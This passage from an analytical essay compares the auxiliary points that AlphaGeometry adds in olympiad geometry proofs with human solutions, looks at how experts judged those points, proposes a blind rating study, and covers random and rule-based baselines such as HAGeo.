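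Shreyasharma then used inversion, and reported solving the problem in 20 minutes, with some of that time spent finding the right inversion. Art of Problem Solving's *Problem 3* gives a solution of this kind and credits it to Chen's notes. It relies on the nine-point circle, which passes through the midpoints of a triangle's sides, the feet of its altitudes and the midpoints of the segments from H to the corners. With some details filled in, the solution is:

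1. The right angles at F and Q put A, F, M and Q on one circle, so HA × HF = HQ × HM. An inversion centred at H, followed by a half-turn about H, therefore swaps A with F and Q with M. It also swaps the circumcircle with the nine-point circle.
2. K moves to a point L on the nine-point circle, and the right angle HKQ becomes a right angle HML. So ML is parallel to AQ.
3. Let T and N be the midpoints of HA and HQ, which also lie on the nine-point circle. TNML is a rectangle, so ML = TN, which is half of AQ. L is therefore equally far from A and Q.
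4. The circle KQH becomes the line ML, and the circle FKM becomes the circle ALQ. The tangent to that circle at L is parallel to AQ because LA = LQ, so it is ML. The line and circle touch, and so did the two original circles.

Chen also files the problem under inversion in his collection of textbook solutions. But Kuzniak and Vivier point out that one of the official solutions uses only angle and ratio chasing, as AlphaGeometry does.

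AlphaGeometry 1 adds X, the midpoint of CH, Y, the midpoint of KM, and Z, the midpoint of BH. Its version of the problem already names O, the circumcentre of ABC, and O₁ and O₂, the centres of the circles KQH and FKM. The goal is to prove that K, O₁ and O₂ lie on one line. The 110 steps come down to the following argument:

1. HQ is a diameter of the circle KQH, so O₁ is the midpoint of HQ. The midpoint rule makes MX parallel to BH, MZ parallel to CH, O₁X parallel to QC, and O₁Z parallel to QB. An angle chase then puts M, X, Z and O₁ on one circle, and the right angle at F puts F on the same circle.
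2. More angle chasing shows that H, M and O₁ lie on one line.
3. Triangles AOM and FO₁Q are similar, and this leads to another similar pair, FO₁K and KOM. So ∠FKO₁ = ∠KMO.
4. Y is the midpoint of the chord KM, so ∠KO₂Y is half the central angle on that chord and equals ∠KFM. This gives ∠FKO₂ = ∠KMO. KO₁ and KO₂ therefore make the same angle with FK, which puts K, O₁ and O₂ on one line.

The circle in step 1 is the nine-point circle, and X and Z are two of its nine points, so the program reconstructs part of a standard figure without naming it. The construction has some geometric motivation, since M, the midpoint of BC, forms useful pairs with the midpoints of BH and CH. A contestant could easily add X and Z for that reason.

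Y is just as familiar but contributes much less to the proof. A person would say at once that ∠MKO₂ = 90° − ∠KFM, because the angle at the centre is twice the angle at F. AlphaGeometry 1's rule for this requires the midpoint of the chord, so the program has to add Y. Chervonyi and colleagues gave AlphaGeometry2's engine a more general rule about central angles, which may make Y unnecessary.

The number of added points doesn't explain why AlphaGeometry 1's proof is so much longer. The human solution above adds four points, H′, T, N (the same point as O₁) and L. It uses H′ to prove in a few lines that Q, H and M are collinear, while AlphaGeometry 1 doesn't reach the corresponding fact, that H, M and O₁ are collinear, until step 66.

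### The 2015 proof as mathematical work

Kuzniak and Vivier gave the first 40 steps of this proof to participants in a workshop on mathematics teaching. The participants recognised a few properties but soon gave up without seeing where the proof was going. The researchers write that if the program were a pupil, it would have enormous logical and computational ability but very little knowledge.

Some of the researchers' difficulties come from how the program writes its proofs. Step 40, where both had stopped reading, derives that O is the circumcentre of ABC, which the problem already gives. Step 103 proves that Y is the midpoint of KM, although the program constructed it as that midpoint. The engine stores a midpoint as two separate facts and recombines them when a rule requires a midpoint.

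Step 25 is ∠XMZ = ∠XO₁Z. As ordinary angles, these add up to 180°, because M and O₁ lie on opposite sides of XZ. The engine ignores multiples of 180°, so the equation is correct in its system, but a reader can't tell this from the printed step.

They go too far in claiming that the program doesn't use even elementary theorems such as the one about the midpoints of two sides. Steps 12 and 14 apply that theorem without naming it. They also describe GPT-4 as part of the system that produced the training data, whereas *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* uses it only for comparison. This mistake doesn't affect their reading of the proof.

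To understand the proof, Kuzniak and Vivier eventually asked Google's Gemini 3 to summarise it. To their surprise, the summary was clear and well organised. It divided the 110 steps into four phases, which allowed them to connect the first with the nine-point circle and the second with the theorem about midpoints. So X and Z have roles that a reader can understand, but these are hard to see among the routine steps of the full proof. The illustration in the Nature paper is much easier to follow because it shows a shortened and edited proof.

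Where someone learned geometry also affects what seems natural to them. Kuzniak and Vivier think geometric transformations make it immediate that H, M and O₁ lie on one line. They associate angle chasing with olympiad training, because contestants come from countries with different curricula and need methods that assume few theorems. They also find angle chasing close to American training and to the older "triangle geometry" that French reformers rejected. A contestant trained in angle chasing might find the program's proof less foreign than Kuzniak and Vivier did, though probably still too long.

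They also chose this problem partly because they suspected an inversion would simplify it. AlphaGeometry cannot use inversion, so its proof was likely to look clumsy by comparison.

### Four reflections at IMO 2014

Problem 3 of IMO 2014 has a convex quadrilateral ABCD with right angles at B and D. The perpendicular from A to BD meets BD at H. There is also a point S on side AB and a point T on side AD, placed so that triangle SCT has H in its interior, ∠CHS − ∠CSB = 90° and ∠THC − ∠DTC = 90°. The task is to prove that BD is tangent to the circle through T, S and H.

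The two angle conditions are hard to use directly. To simplify the one at S, we draw the perpendicular to CS at C and let it meet the line AB at U. In the right-angled triangle SCU, the angle at U is 90° − ∠CSB, and by the condition, ∠CHS = 90° + ∠CSB. These angles add to 180°, so C, H, S and U lie on one circle with diameter SU. The condition therefore means that the circle through C, H and S has its centre on AB. Similarly, the circle through C, H and T has its centre on AD.

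Chervonyi and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that most contestants used ratio chasing (possibly with Apollonius circles), trigonometry or inversion. To solve the problem with ratios, let P and R be the two centres on AB and AD, and O the centre of the circle TSH. The aim is to show that O lies on AH. Since PS = PH, the perpendicular bisector of HS also bisects ∠APH, so it divides AH in the ratio PA:PH. Similarly, the perpendicular bisector of HT divides AH in the ratio RA:RH. The two bisectors meet at O, so it is enough to prove that these ratios are equal. This means showing that P and R lie on the same Apollonius circle, which consists of all points whose distances from A and H have a given ratio.

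AlphaGeometry2 uses reflections instead. It reflects H in AD to get F, in AB to get G, and in ST to get I. It also adds a fourth point, E, which the journal paper defines as the reflection of S in OH but also places on the circle centred at S through H, G and I. These descriptions normally conflict. The reflection of H in OS would lie on that circle, so the definition of E probably has H and S swapped.

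The paper also seems to swap two other centres. It gives C as the centre of the circle through F, H and I, and T as the centre of the circle through F, G and I. These should be the other way round. For example, if A = (0, 2), B = (−1, 0), C = (1, −1) and D = (2, 0), then H = (0, 0), F = (2, 2) and G = (−1.6, 0.8). C is √10 from both F and G but √2 from H, so it can't be the centre of a circle through F and H.

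These slips make the outline hard to follow, but the reflections themselves work well. In fact, a person can finish the problem with only F, G and I:

1. The circle CHS has its centre on AB, so it also contains G. Since SH = SG, the line CS bisects ∠HCG. In the same way, F lies on the circle CHT, and CT bisects ∠HCF.
2. AC is a diameter of the circle through A, B, C and D, which gives ∠BAH = ∠CAD. It follows that ∠GAC and ∠FAC are both equal to ∠BAD. Since AG = AH = AF, triangles GAC and FAC are congruent, and CG = CF.
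3. Reflect G in CS and F in CT. Both images lie on the ray CH, at the same distance from C, so they are the same point. This point is as far from S as H is, and as far from T as H is, so it must be I. Therefore C, H and I lie on one line, which is perpendicular to ST.
4. The congruent triangles also give ∠AFC = ∠AGC. Carrying both angles back to H by the reflections gives ∠AHT + ∠THI = ∠AHS + ∠SHI. HA and HI both divide ∠SHT, so ∠AHT + ∠AHS = ∠THI + ∠SHI. Together these equations give ∠AHS = ∠THI.
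5. Since HI is perpendicular to ST, ∠THI = 90° − ∠HTS. This is also the angle between HS and the radius HO. So O lies on AH, and OH is perpendicular to BD.

The argument needs AH to be perpendicular to BD but never uses the fact that H lies on BD. This agrees with the journal paper, which reports that AlphaGeometry2 proved the more general statement that OH is perpendicular to BD. If H lies on BD, this implies that the circle touches BD.

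The reflections are familiar, and F and G are also well motivated. When a circle's centre lies on a known line, reflecting a point on the circle in that line gives another point on the circle. F and G also form a symmetrical pair, so AlphaGeometry2 sometimes adds both halves of a symmetrical construction, as a person would. Point I is harder to think of, although the circles centred at S and T that pass through H meet again there. E has no obvious motivation. The engine may need it because it can't easily make the move in step 3, or the program may have kept an unnecessary point.

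Chervonyi and colleagues call the result "an extraordinary angle chasing proof", and it is a surprising alternative to ratios. But the first two reflections are quite ordinary moves once a solver knows that the two centres lie on AB and AD.

### Thirteen points in a shortlist problem

In the shortlist problem, triangle ABC has incentre I, and X, Y and Z are the incentres of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB. The task is to prove that if XYZ is equilateral, then ABC is equilateral. Skoljka's *IMO Shortlist 2009 problem G7* (2012) lists Mirsaleh Bahavarnia of Iran as the proposer.

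The problem is difficult because X, Y and Z depend on quarters of the angles of ABC, while the condition is about the distances between X, Y and Z. As far as Chervonyi and colleagues know, it previously had only computational solutions. They use "computational" loosely, since their examples include a proof by contradiction that uses an inequality, as well as complex numbers and trigonometry.

Trigonometry gives a short solution with no added points. Write α, β and γ for a quarter of the angles at A, B and C, so that α + β + γ = 45°, and let r be the radius of the incircle of ABC:

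1. Triangle BIX has the angle β at B and 90° + γ at X. Since BI = r/sin 2β, the sine rule gives IX = r/(2 cos β cos γ). The same calculation for Y and Z shows that IX, IY and IZ are in the ratio cos α : cos β : cos γ.
2. ∠XIY = 135° − γ and ∠ZIX = 135° − β. By the cosine rule, XZ² − XY² is a positive number times sin(γ − β) sin(45° + α).
3. If XY = XZ, this product is zero. The second factor is positive, so β = γ and AB = AC. Using XY = YZ in the same way gives AB = BC.

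This proves slightly more than the problem asks. Whenever two sides of XYZ are equal, two sides of ABC are equal as well.

AlphaGeometry2 can't calculate like this, and its developers expected it to fail. It succeeded by adding nine circumcentres, two reflections, and two points that form equilateral triangles with I and Z. Chervonyi and colleagues list the points without explaining each one, but the geometry suggests what several of them are for.

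One of the reflections is X₁₁, the image of Z in BI. BI bisects the angle at B, and BZ and BX bisect its two halves, so the lines BZ and BX are mirror images in BI. But the points Z and X are mirror images only if the angles at A and C are equal. The program proves that X₁₁ and X are the same point, which makes two sides of ABC equal. X₁₁ is a phantom point with a clear motivation, since reflecting one incentre to see whether it lands on the other is a reasonable way to look for symmetry.

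X₉ and X₁₀, the two points that form equilateral triangles with I and Z, could also plausibly serve to move the length IX. Because XYZ is equilateral, a 60° rotation about Z in the right direction takes X to Y. The same rotation takes I to X₉ or X₁₀, so the distance from that point to Y equals IX. Contestants often add an equilateral triangle to move a length to a more useful place.

The circumcentres are harder to explain as human choices. X₁ is the centre of the circle through B, I and X, and X₂ is the centre of the circle through A, I and Y. The angles BXI and AYI are both 90° + ∠C/4, so the isosceles triangles BX₁I and AX₂I are similar. The ratio of BI to AI therefore equals the ratio of the circles' radii. A contestant would get this from the sine rule, which relates a side and its opposite angle to the radius of the circumcircle. The engine has no sine rule, so it needs the centres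 in the figure before it can use the radii.

Circumcentres are familiar, and they are useful to the program because they produce similar isosceles triangles, but a contestant would have little reason to add nine of them to a figure already crowded with incentres. Chervonyi and colleagues agree that the constructions seem "very counter-intuitive" and that most humans wouldn't make them, yet they call the solution elegant. That description is hard to accept for a proof with thirteen extra points when three lines of trigonometry are enough. A reader could check the proof but would struggle to keep the whole argument in mind.

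### Extra points in place of other tools

The added points in all three solutions are midpoints, reflections, circumcentres and corners of equilateral triangles, all of which contestants use. The number of points would be remarkable in a human proof only in the shortlist solution. The 2014 and 2015 solutions are unfamiliar mostly because of the choice of method and, in 2015, the length of the proof.

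The shortlist problem is also the best evidence that long lists of points can replace missing tools, since the circumcentres partly replace the sine rule. In the 2015 problem, Y makes up for a narrow rule about central angles. X and Z help the engine recover facts about the nine-point circle that a contestant would quote, but a person who only chased angles might add them too. The 2014 problem is weaker evidence that added points replace missing tools. AlphaGeometry2 can chase ratios, yet it found an angle proof, perhaps only because the search reached the reflections first.

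One could test the explanation by giving the engine a form of the sine rule and checking which of the thirteen points became unnecessary. If most of the circumcentres did, they would reflect the engine's limits more than any unusual creativity in the language model. The test would also need problems that the developers hadn't selected. Chervonyi and colleagues tried AlphaGeometry2 on 30 of the hardest shortlist problems and it solved 20, but they discuss the added points in only this one of those solutions.

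## How experts judged the constructions

Evan Chen and Joseph Myers, who both have long olympiad experience, thought the AlphaGeometry proofs they read deserved full marks. Chen read proofs by AlphaGeometry 1, and Myers read one by AlphaGeometry2. Their judgments are good evidence that the proofs are correct, but much weaker evidence that a contestant would have added the same auxiliary points.

### What Chen and Myers graded

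AlphaGeometry 1 solved both geometry problems from IMO 2000 and both from IMO 2015. Two perfect solutions are worth 14 of the 42 points, enough for a bronze medal in either year. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* reports that the developers sent these four solutions to Chen, the coach of the US team, who recommended full scores. Trieu Trinh, the first author, later explained that he wanted extra scrutiny for any claim that involved IMO marks. So the review was meant to check the scores, not to judge how natural the points were.

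Two of the four solutions Chen graded may have contained no auxiliary points. Chervonyi and colleagues showed that AlphaGeometry2's engine solves Problem 1 of IMO 2000 and Problem 4 of IMO 2015 by itself. AlphaGeometry 1's engine was almost as strong, solving 14 of the problems in IMO-AG-30 compared with 15 for AlphaGeometry2's, so it probably solved these two by itself as well. The other two, Problem 6 of 2000 and Problem 3 of 2015, did need points from the language model.

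Chen told Google DeepMind that the output was impressive because it was "both verifiable and clean". Earlier AI solutions to proof problems were only sometimes correct, and people had to check them. He added that AlphaGeometry uses classical rules about angles and similar triangles "just as students do". This remark is about the steps of the proof, and a proof that uses only rules every contestant knows can still begin with a point that none of them would have tried.

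Chen was comparing AlphaGeometry with a program that calculates with coordinates. One such approach, Wu's method, dates from the 1970s. It turns a figure into polynomial equations and decides whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't produce a proof that a person can read. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that it solves 15 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. Compared with that kind of output, even AlphaGeometry 1's very long proof of the 2015 problem is clean. Chen graded that proof as one of four solutions, and Kuzniak and Vivier gave up reading it at step 40. They disagree with Chen about it, probably because a grader expects to check every line and they were hoping to follow an idea.

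Myers, who has two IMO gold medals and chaired the committee that selected the problems for IMO 2024, gave AlphaGeometry2's proof of Problem 4 seven points. The proof adds a point E, the foot of a perpendicular. But a correct proof using the human solvers' point T, or a correct calculation with no added point, would earn the same score.

Six months earlier, in the Lean community's thread *AlphaGeometry* (2024), Myers had explained what does lose marks. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Problem 2 of IMO 2002 asks for a proof that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle, and the statement limits one angle to less than 120°. Without that limit the point could be an excentre, so contestants who didn't use the limit got at most six points. AlphaGeometry 1's language can't express it. Trinh confirmed that the program had proved only that the point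 is an incentre or an excentre, and Myers thought the program should therefore be credited with no more than six points.

He also mentioned Problem 6 of IMO 2023, where contestants could lose marks for failing to prove that six points don't all lie on one circle. Such deductions are for gaps in the logic. If a proof is complete, its score doesn't depend on whether the constructed points are strange or elegant, although the jury can reward elegance with a special prize.

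The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who scored the 2024 solutions with Myers, told Google DeepMind (2024) that it was "very impressive" for the program to find "a non-obvious construction like this". His remark isn't safe evidence about the geometry, because he may not have meant point E. He was also scoring solutions by AlphaProof, a separate system that solved algebra problems, and mathematicians use "construction" for functions and numerical examples as well as for points.

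### A lower-level toolkit and superhuman creativity

The developers have described the program in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues wrote that it works with "a much lower-level toolkit for proving than humans do". They saw this as a weakness that limits the training data, the number of problems solved and the readability of the proofs. In 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues wrote that "our geometry experts and IMO medalists" consider many of its solutions to show "superhuman creativity". Three people, including Trinh, co-wrote both papers, so the two descriptions don't come from rival groups.

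Both descriptions can be true because the first is about rules and the second is mainly about points. A solver with fewer theorems has to rely more on the figure. In the 2009 shortlist problem, for example, the program added circumcentres that partly replace the sine rule. A reader who doesn't know that the engine lacks the sine rule will find the circles surprising and won't see why they are there.

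AlphaGeometry2 has the same limitation. Chervonyi and colleagues report that they kept its engine at roughly the same logical strength as the old one, so the 2024 description still largely applies. They now present the simple toolkit as part of the achievement, because the program solves hard problems without advanced geometrical knowledge.

The word "superhuman" is still doubtful. Chervonyi and colleagues say that the program finds solutions "that humans normally would not come up with", which describes what people usually do. A superhuman solution would have to be one that people couldn't find, or could find only with great difficulty. Contestants who know the sine rule have no reason to draw nine circumcentres, so we can't judge their ability from the fact that they don't.

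The paper's first example of superhuman creativity, the 2024 problem, is a poor one. People solved the problem with a different point and a shorter argument, and one of them called that point obvious. The reflections in the 2014 problem are a better example because most contestants approached it by other methods, but two of the reflections were fairly ordinary.

Chen's comparison with students fits the 2024 description if it concerns only the rules the program uses. Students chase angles and look for similar triangles, but they can also use inversion or the radical axis, which the program lacks. The statements about readability are harder to reconcile. Trinh and colleagues call the proofs "human-readable" in their abstract, then list readability among the things that the low-level toolkit limits.

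"Just as students do" and "superhuman creativity" are harder to reconcile. They don't strictly contradict each other, since Chen was describing the first program's rules and Chervonyi and colleagues were describing the second program's solutions. But finding a point that a good student would try isn't superhuman, and a reader who saw only the two phrases would get opposite impressions of the constructions.

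### What outside commentators said

Mathematicians and programmers began discussing AlphaGeometry 1 in the Lean thread on the day the Nature paper appeared. Most were impressed. The mathematician Heather Macbeth thought the headline score of 25 out of 30 was too generous, given how the problems had been selected and translated. She would have put it at about 21 out of 32, but she still admired the result. Only one participant, who used the name Ning DY, asked much about the added points.

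Ning DY's first impression was that the program adds far fewer points than people do, especially on hard problems. For example, it added only two in Problem 6 of IMO 2019. This is plausible for AlphaGeometry 1, which deletes unnecessary points from its finished proofs and can chase angles for a hundred steps where a person would look for a shortcut. There are exceptions, such as the shortlist problem, where AlphaGeometry's proof used thirteen added points.

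Ning DY also compared the added points with the construction list. The points seemed to come from exactly the listed operations or direct combinations of them. Ning DY asked whether the program had ever made a creative or uncommon construction unrelated to the list, but nobody in the thread answered.

A limited set of construction types doesn't rule out creativity, since contestants also build most of their points from midpoints, reflections and intersections. Constructing E as the foot of a perpendicular is routine, but choosing the point A and the line BI from all the points and lines in the figure might be creative. Ning DY's observation does suggest that the program isn't inventing new kinds of geometrical object.

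Other participants doubted how far the proofs are "verifiable". Julien Narboux, who praised both the improved engine and the machine learning, pointed out that the midpoint rule makes sense only if the ends of the third side are different points, a condition the rule omits. Myers noticed that the printed proofs didn't seem to establish conditions of this kind. Mirek Olšák, who later co-wrote the AlphaGeometry2 paper, explained that one can't translate the proofs directly into formal mathematics because the program takes the arrangement of points from a numerical drawing.

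A computer can therefore verify AlphaGeometry 1's proofs by the program's own rules, with some help from a drawing. This standard is weaker than verification in Lean and closer to that of contestants, who also leave out conditions that look obvious and, as Myers noted, often don't need to prove them. AlphaGeometry2's proofs state more of these conditions, such as that two points are distinct or that two triangles have the same orientation.

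Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist with three IMO gold medals, made the most direct comparison with human training in the press coverage. In Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians*, he called the method plausible and "in some ways similar" to how contestants train. The comparison is reasonable, because contestants learn by working through many problems. Scholze was talking about how the program learns and didn't comment on any particular construction.

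The same article suggests that AlphaGeometry 1 struggles with the same challenges as people, because its proofs were generally longer for problems on which contestants did badly. The data support this only in part. Of the problems the program solved, the three hardest for contestants did have exceptionally long proofs and needed added points. But among problems on which contestants averaged more than 3.5 points, Trinh and colleagues found almost no correlation between human scores and proof length (−0.06). Proof length is also a poor measure of whether two solvers find the same idea hard.

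Reactions to AlphaGeometry2 were similarly mixed, though the ones described here did not concern the points it constructed. On the day of the announcement, Wieser (2024) opened a thread titled *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. In it, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked about claiming a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, but he also congratulated the team on far surpassing earlier systems. His objection to the time taken doesn't apply to the geometry problem, which took 19 seconds.

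Marcus makes a broader criticism in *AlphaGeometry2*, that bright high-school students can easily solve many kinds of geometry problem that the program can't express. Yet he considers both versions of AlphaGeometry flagship examples of successful AI that combines neural networks with symbolic rules. Given his criticism, it is odd to call the program "superhuman" without qualification, since it can't take in some school exercises. But the criticism doesn't show whether the program's points are natural in the problems it does solve.

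### How much the judgements are worth

The developers chose the solutions for all the main judgements except the 2024 grade, where the olympiad supplied the problem. Chen graded solutions from two years in which the program had solved every geometry problem. The AlphaGeometry2 paper discusses four solutions in detail, although the program solved 42 problems in IMO-AG-50 and another 20 from the shortlists. The developers probably picked the most surprising ones, which would make the program's constructions look stranger than they usually are.

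Chervonyi and colleagues don't name the experts who saw superhuman creativity or say how many there were, what they were asked, or whether any disagreed. "Many" could mean most of the solutions or a handful. Nobody outside the project can check the claim, though it may well be an honest summary of conversations with very good geometers.

The known judges were also aware that a computer had written the proofs, which could bias them in either direction. An expert who expects clumsy output may be pleasantly surprised by a sensible auxiliary point, and one who expects brilliance may admire a detour they would consider inefficient in a student's solution.

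No one published a scale for naturalness either. "Clean", "elegant", "unconventional" and "creative" describe different qualities. A point can be surprising but have an obvious use, or be standard but contribute almost nothing until step 103. A judge who calls a whole solution creative hasn't identified which of its points made it so.

The wording of AlphaGeometry 1's proofs can also make a well-motivated point look arbitrary. The system writes its proofs in a formal language, and Trinh and colleagues used a simple template to turn them into English. A template puts routine steps and the key step in the same sort of sentence, with no explanation of why a point might help.

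Producing the English version can also introduce errors. Myers noticed that one English version of the 2002 problem defined two different points, E and F, as the circumcentre of the same triangle. He couldn't see this mistake in the formal version, and Trinh agreed that errors had probably arisen when the document was generated. These points belonged to the problem itself, but the same error in an auxiliary point would make a sensible construction look absurd.

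People wrote commentary for the featured AlphaGeometry2 solutions, explaining, for example, that point E "elegantly ties" together parts of the figure that seem unrelated. That kind of introduction makes the constructions look better, and it would do the same for a contestant's.

### A blind comparison

A fairer test would mix constructions by people and by AlphaGeometry without telling the raters where each one came from. The raters shouldn't have seen the problems before, because anyone who remembers the official solution will tend to find its auxiliary points natural. Castelvecchi (2025) reports that AI researchers regard fresh problems as the most reliable test of their systems, since the solutions can't have leaked into the training data. AlphaGeometry2 solved one fresh problem, Problem 2 of IMO 2025, in 20 seconds, but a useful study would need perhaps 20 problems.

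For each problem, the organisers would choose at random one construction from the contestants' scripts and one from the program's successful proofs. They would also include a decoy, a valid point that didn't lead to a proof, because otherwise the raters would soon learn that every point they saw was useful. The organisers should also record how many contestants calculated without adding anything, since a comparison of added points alone would leave those contestants out.

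One editor would then rewrite all the proofs in the same style and redraw the figures. The editor would describe each point in the simplest way, whether a person or a program had suggested it. For example, E would become "the foot of the perpendicular from A to BI". Sets of points should be similar in size where possible, since thirteen points with numbered names would reveal that a program had suggested them.

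Each rater would see only one construction per problem and would go through four stages:

1. Study the problem for 15 minutes and write down any points worth trying.
2. See the construction without a proof, rate how likely they would have been to try it, and give a reason for adding it if they can think of one.
3. Read the proof, rate how clear the construction's role is, and answer the question from stage 2 again.
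4. Guess whether a person or a program chose the construction.

The raters would stop after stage 2 for the decoys. With 20 problems and three constructions for each, 30 raters would provide ten ratings per construction. The raters should include contestants and coaches from several countries, because people trained in angle chasing and people who learned geometry through transformations may find different points natural.

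The first two stages measure whether a point is motivated. Stage 1 is probably the better measure because it records the points people think of and doesn't depend on how generously they rate. Stage 3 measures readability. Hindsight is a serious problem when judges have already read the proof, and the change in the second answer shows how much it affects the raters. If the raters guess the source correctly much more than half the time, the editing hasn't hidden it well enough.

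For the 2024 problem, many raters might list T and very few might list E. They might still rate E highly after reading the proof. A low rating before the proof and a high one afterwards would be reasonable evidence that a construction is surprising but readable, which is close to what people often mean by creative. Low ratings at both stages would suggest that the point is useful mainly to the engine.

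To test whether a construction is superhuman, the organisers would need a second group of strong solvers limited to the engine's rules, which for the shortlist problem would mean working without the sine rule. If these solvers eventually drew the same circumcentres, the points would be a natural choice under those rules. If they failed after a long attempt, the case for calling the program's solution superhuman would be stronger.

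## What random points and hand-written rules can solve

AlphaGeometry 1's engine solves 14 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 by itself and 25 with the language model's help. Whether this gain shows that the model chooses points well, perhaps much as people do, depends on how other ways of choosing points perform with a similar engine. If a program that picks points at random solves almost as many problems, a solved problem is weak evidence that the solver chose its points sensibly.

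### Rules of thumb from earlier programs

According to *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, researchers have worked on auxiliary constructions since the field began in 1959, when Herbert Gelernter described his geometry-proving program. They usually wrote the methods by hand. Noboru Matsuda and Kurt VanLehn's Gramy (2004), for example, adds something to the figure only if that lets it apply a rule that would prove the current goal. This resembles Pólya's advice to draw whatever a remembered result needs.

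The 18 rules of thumb supplied by Chou and colleagues instead add points based on patterns in the figure. Duan and colleagues give an example of this kind of fixed rule. If M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of CD, the rule adds the midpoint of AD. Since CD and DC are the same segment, it also suggests the midpoint of AC. This is the point P used to solve the quadrilateral problem in the section on human solvers. Contestants add P out of habit, to give each of the two midpoints a partner, and the programmers wrote that habit into a rule.

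Trinh and colleagues ran the 18 rules with two engines, the older one, which lacks algebra, and their own. To compare the rules fairly with the language model, they used 250 processors for an hour and a half, each trying different sets of suggested points.

| Engine | Who or what chose the points | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | No added points | 7 |
| Rules only | 18 hand-written rules of thumb | 9 |
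| Rules and algebra | No added points | 14 |
| Rules and algebra | GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules and algebra | 18 hand-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| Rules and algebra | AlphaGeometry 1's language model | 25 |

The same 18 rules of thumb helped the older engine solve two more problems and the newer one four more, probably because the newer engine's algebra lets it do more with each point. The newer engine left 16 problems that needed added points. The rules solved four of them and the language model solved 11.

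The gap was much smaller on an easier set of 231 problems, mostly textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and famous theorems. The engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry 1 solved 98.7%. Trinh and colleagues argue that hand-written methods can capture only the human experience that people can express as fixed rules. The IMO results seemed to support this argument, but the team had tested only one set of rules, which was more than twenty years old.

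### Choosing points at random

Duan and colleagues built a new engine and first tested it with points added at random. The program picks a random construction, applies it to random objects in the figure, and repeats this for up to six rounds. Then the engine looks for a proof. If it finds none, the program goes back to the original figure and tries again.

The random method solved 24 of the 30 problems with 4,096 attempts per problem. It used no neural network and ran on 64 processor cores with a limit of an hour and a half. An average silver medallist scores 22.9 on these problems. The December 2025 preprint by Duan and colleagues reported 25 solved with the random method, but a difference of one is unimportant for a method that depends on chance.

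They also lower AlphaGeometry 1's score from 25 to 24, because step 9 of its proof of IMO 2020 Problem 1 is valid only if three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. By their count, random points therefore did as well as a language model trained on 100 million theorems.

The program chooses at random from a fixed set of constructions taken from the drawing program GeoGebra, rather than placing points anywhere in the plane. A person chose midpoints, perpendiculars and intersections for the set, and this rules out nearly all of the infinitely many useless points before the program makes its first choice.

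A rough calculation shows why random choice can then work. If only three types of construction are allowed, a figure with ten points, no three on a line, has 495 possible constructions: 45 midpoints, 90 reflections of one point in another, and 360 feet of perpendiculars from a point to a line through two others. If the program chooses among them with equal probability, and the list grows as it adds points, a particular construction has about a 0.7% chance of appearing in an attempt with six rounds and should appear about 28 times over 4,096 attempts.

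If a proof needs two particular constructions, the chance that both appear in the same attempt is only about 0.004%, so over 4,096 attempts the program has roughly a 15% chance of ever trying them together. The odds are worse for a real program, which has more kinds of construction to choose from, although several different points may also lead to a proof. Random search should therefore do well on problems that need one good point and badly on those that need a particular combination. Many of the problems in IMO-AG-30 are of the easier kind, since one or two added points are enough for most of the problems that AlphaGeometry 1 solved with its language model.

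### Points that lie on something else

Duan and colleagues then replaced most of the random choices with a preference. The resulting program, HAGeo, calculates the coordinates of possible new points and looks for ones that lie on a line or circle for no obvious reason. The midpoint of AB always lies on the line AB, so that doesn't count. If it also lies on a circle already in the figure, the program adds it to a list of candidates. The list includes:

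- points where at least three lines or circles meet, at least one of them a line
- midpoints that lie on another line or circle
- reflections of one point in another that lie on another line or circle
- feet of perpendiculars that lie on another line
- existing points that the program can describe in a second way, which allows phantom-point arguments

The program also keeps some completely random constructions. In each round it lists all the candidates and picks one at random, so it favors a type of point but doesn't rank the candidates.

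HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs. It also solved the geometry problems of IMO 2024 and IMO 2025 in less than 20 seconds each.

One of the 28 is Problem 6 of IMO 2008, in which a circle with centre I touches the lines of all four sides of a quadrilateral ABCD. HAGeo adds the feet of two perpendiculars, one from I to the line joining B to the incentre of triangle BCD, and one from B to the line IC. The second foot is an example of a coincidence, because it also lies on the line through the points where the circle touches AB and CD. The point E that AlphaGeometry2 added to the 2024 problem belongs to the same known configuration.

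### Whether this is a human strategy

HAGeo's rule resembles what contestants do when they notice in an accurate drawing that a point seems to lie on a circle for no obvious reason, except that HAGeo uses coordinates instead of a ruler and compass. Duan and colleagues give the example of reflecting the orthocentre H in the midpoint of BC, which produces a point on the circumcircle. The user Shreyasharma began a solution to the 2015 problem with this reflection.

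The rule also picks out all three of the points that the earlier section on single added points compared:

- The human solvers' point T in the 2024 problem is the reflection of A in I, and it lies on both of the tangents that the problem describes.
- AlphaGeometry2's point E in the same problem is the foot of a perpendicular, and it lies on the line KL as well as the line through two touching points, so it qualifies if the program treats either line as part of the figure.
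- AlphaGeometry2's point D in the 2013 problem is the midpoint of the segment joining two excentres, and it lies on the circumcircle.

So someone could find the supposedly unconventional points E and D by looking for coincidences in a good drawing, without any special creativity. That makes these points better motivated than they seemed. But the rule doesn't distinguish T, which David's group found obvious, from E, which they apparently never thought of. It lists points with interesting properties, and an olympiad figure may have dozens. A contestant still has to decide which to pursue, while HAGeo can try them all.

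Some of the most natural human constructions don't satisfy the rule. The midpoint of the base of an isosceles triangle lies on no other line or circle in the figure. The same is true of P, the midpoint of the diagonal in the quadrilateral problem, even though the older rule about pairs of midpoints suggests it immediately. HAGeo could still add either point as a random construction. People add these points, which need not look special beforehand, because they expect to use them, for example to make two triangles or to apply the midpoint theorem twice.

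HAGeo's rule encodes one of several human strategies, but it ignores the statement to be proved. Gramy's rule starts from that statement, so it covers a different part of human practice. Both programs choose constructions for reasons that contestants would recognise, without needing a neural network to do so.

### The faster engine and the number of attempts

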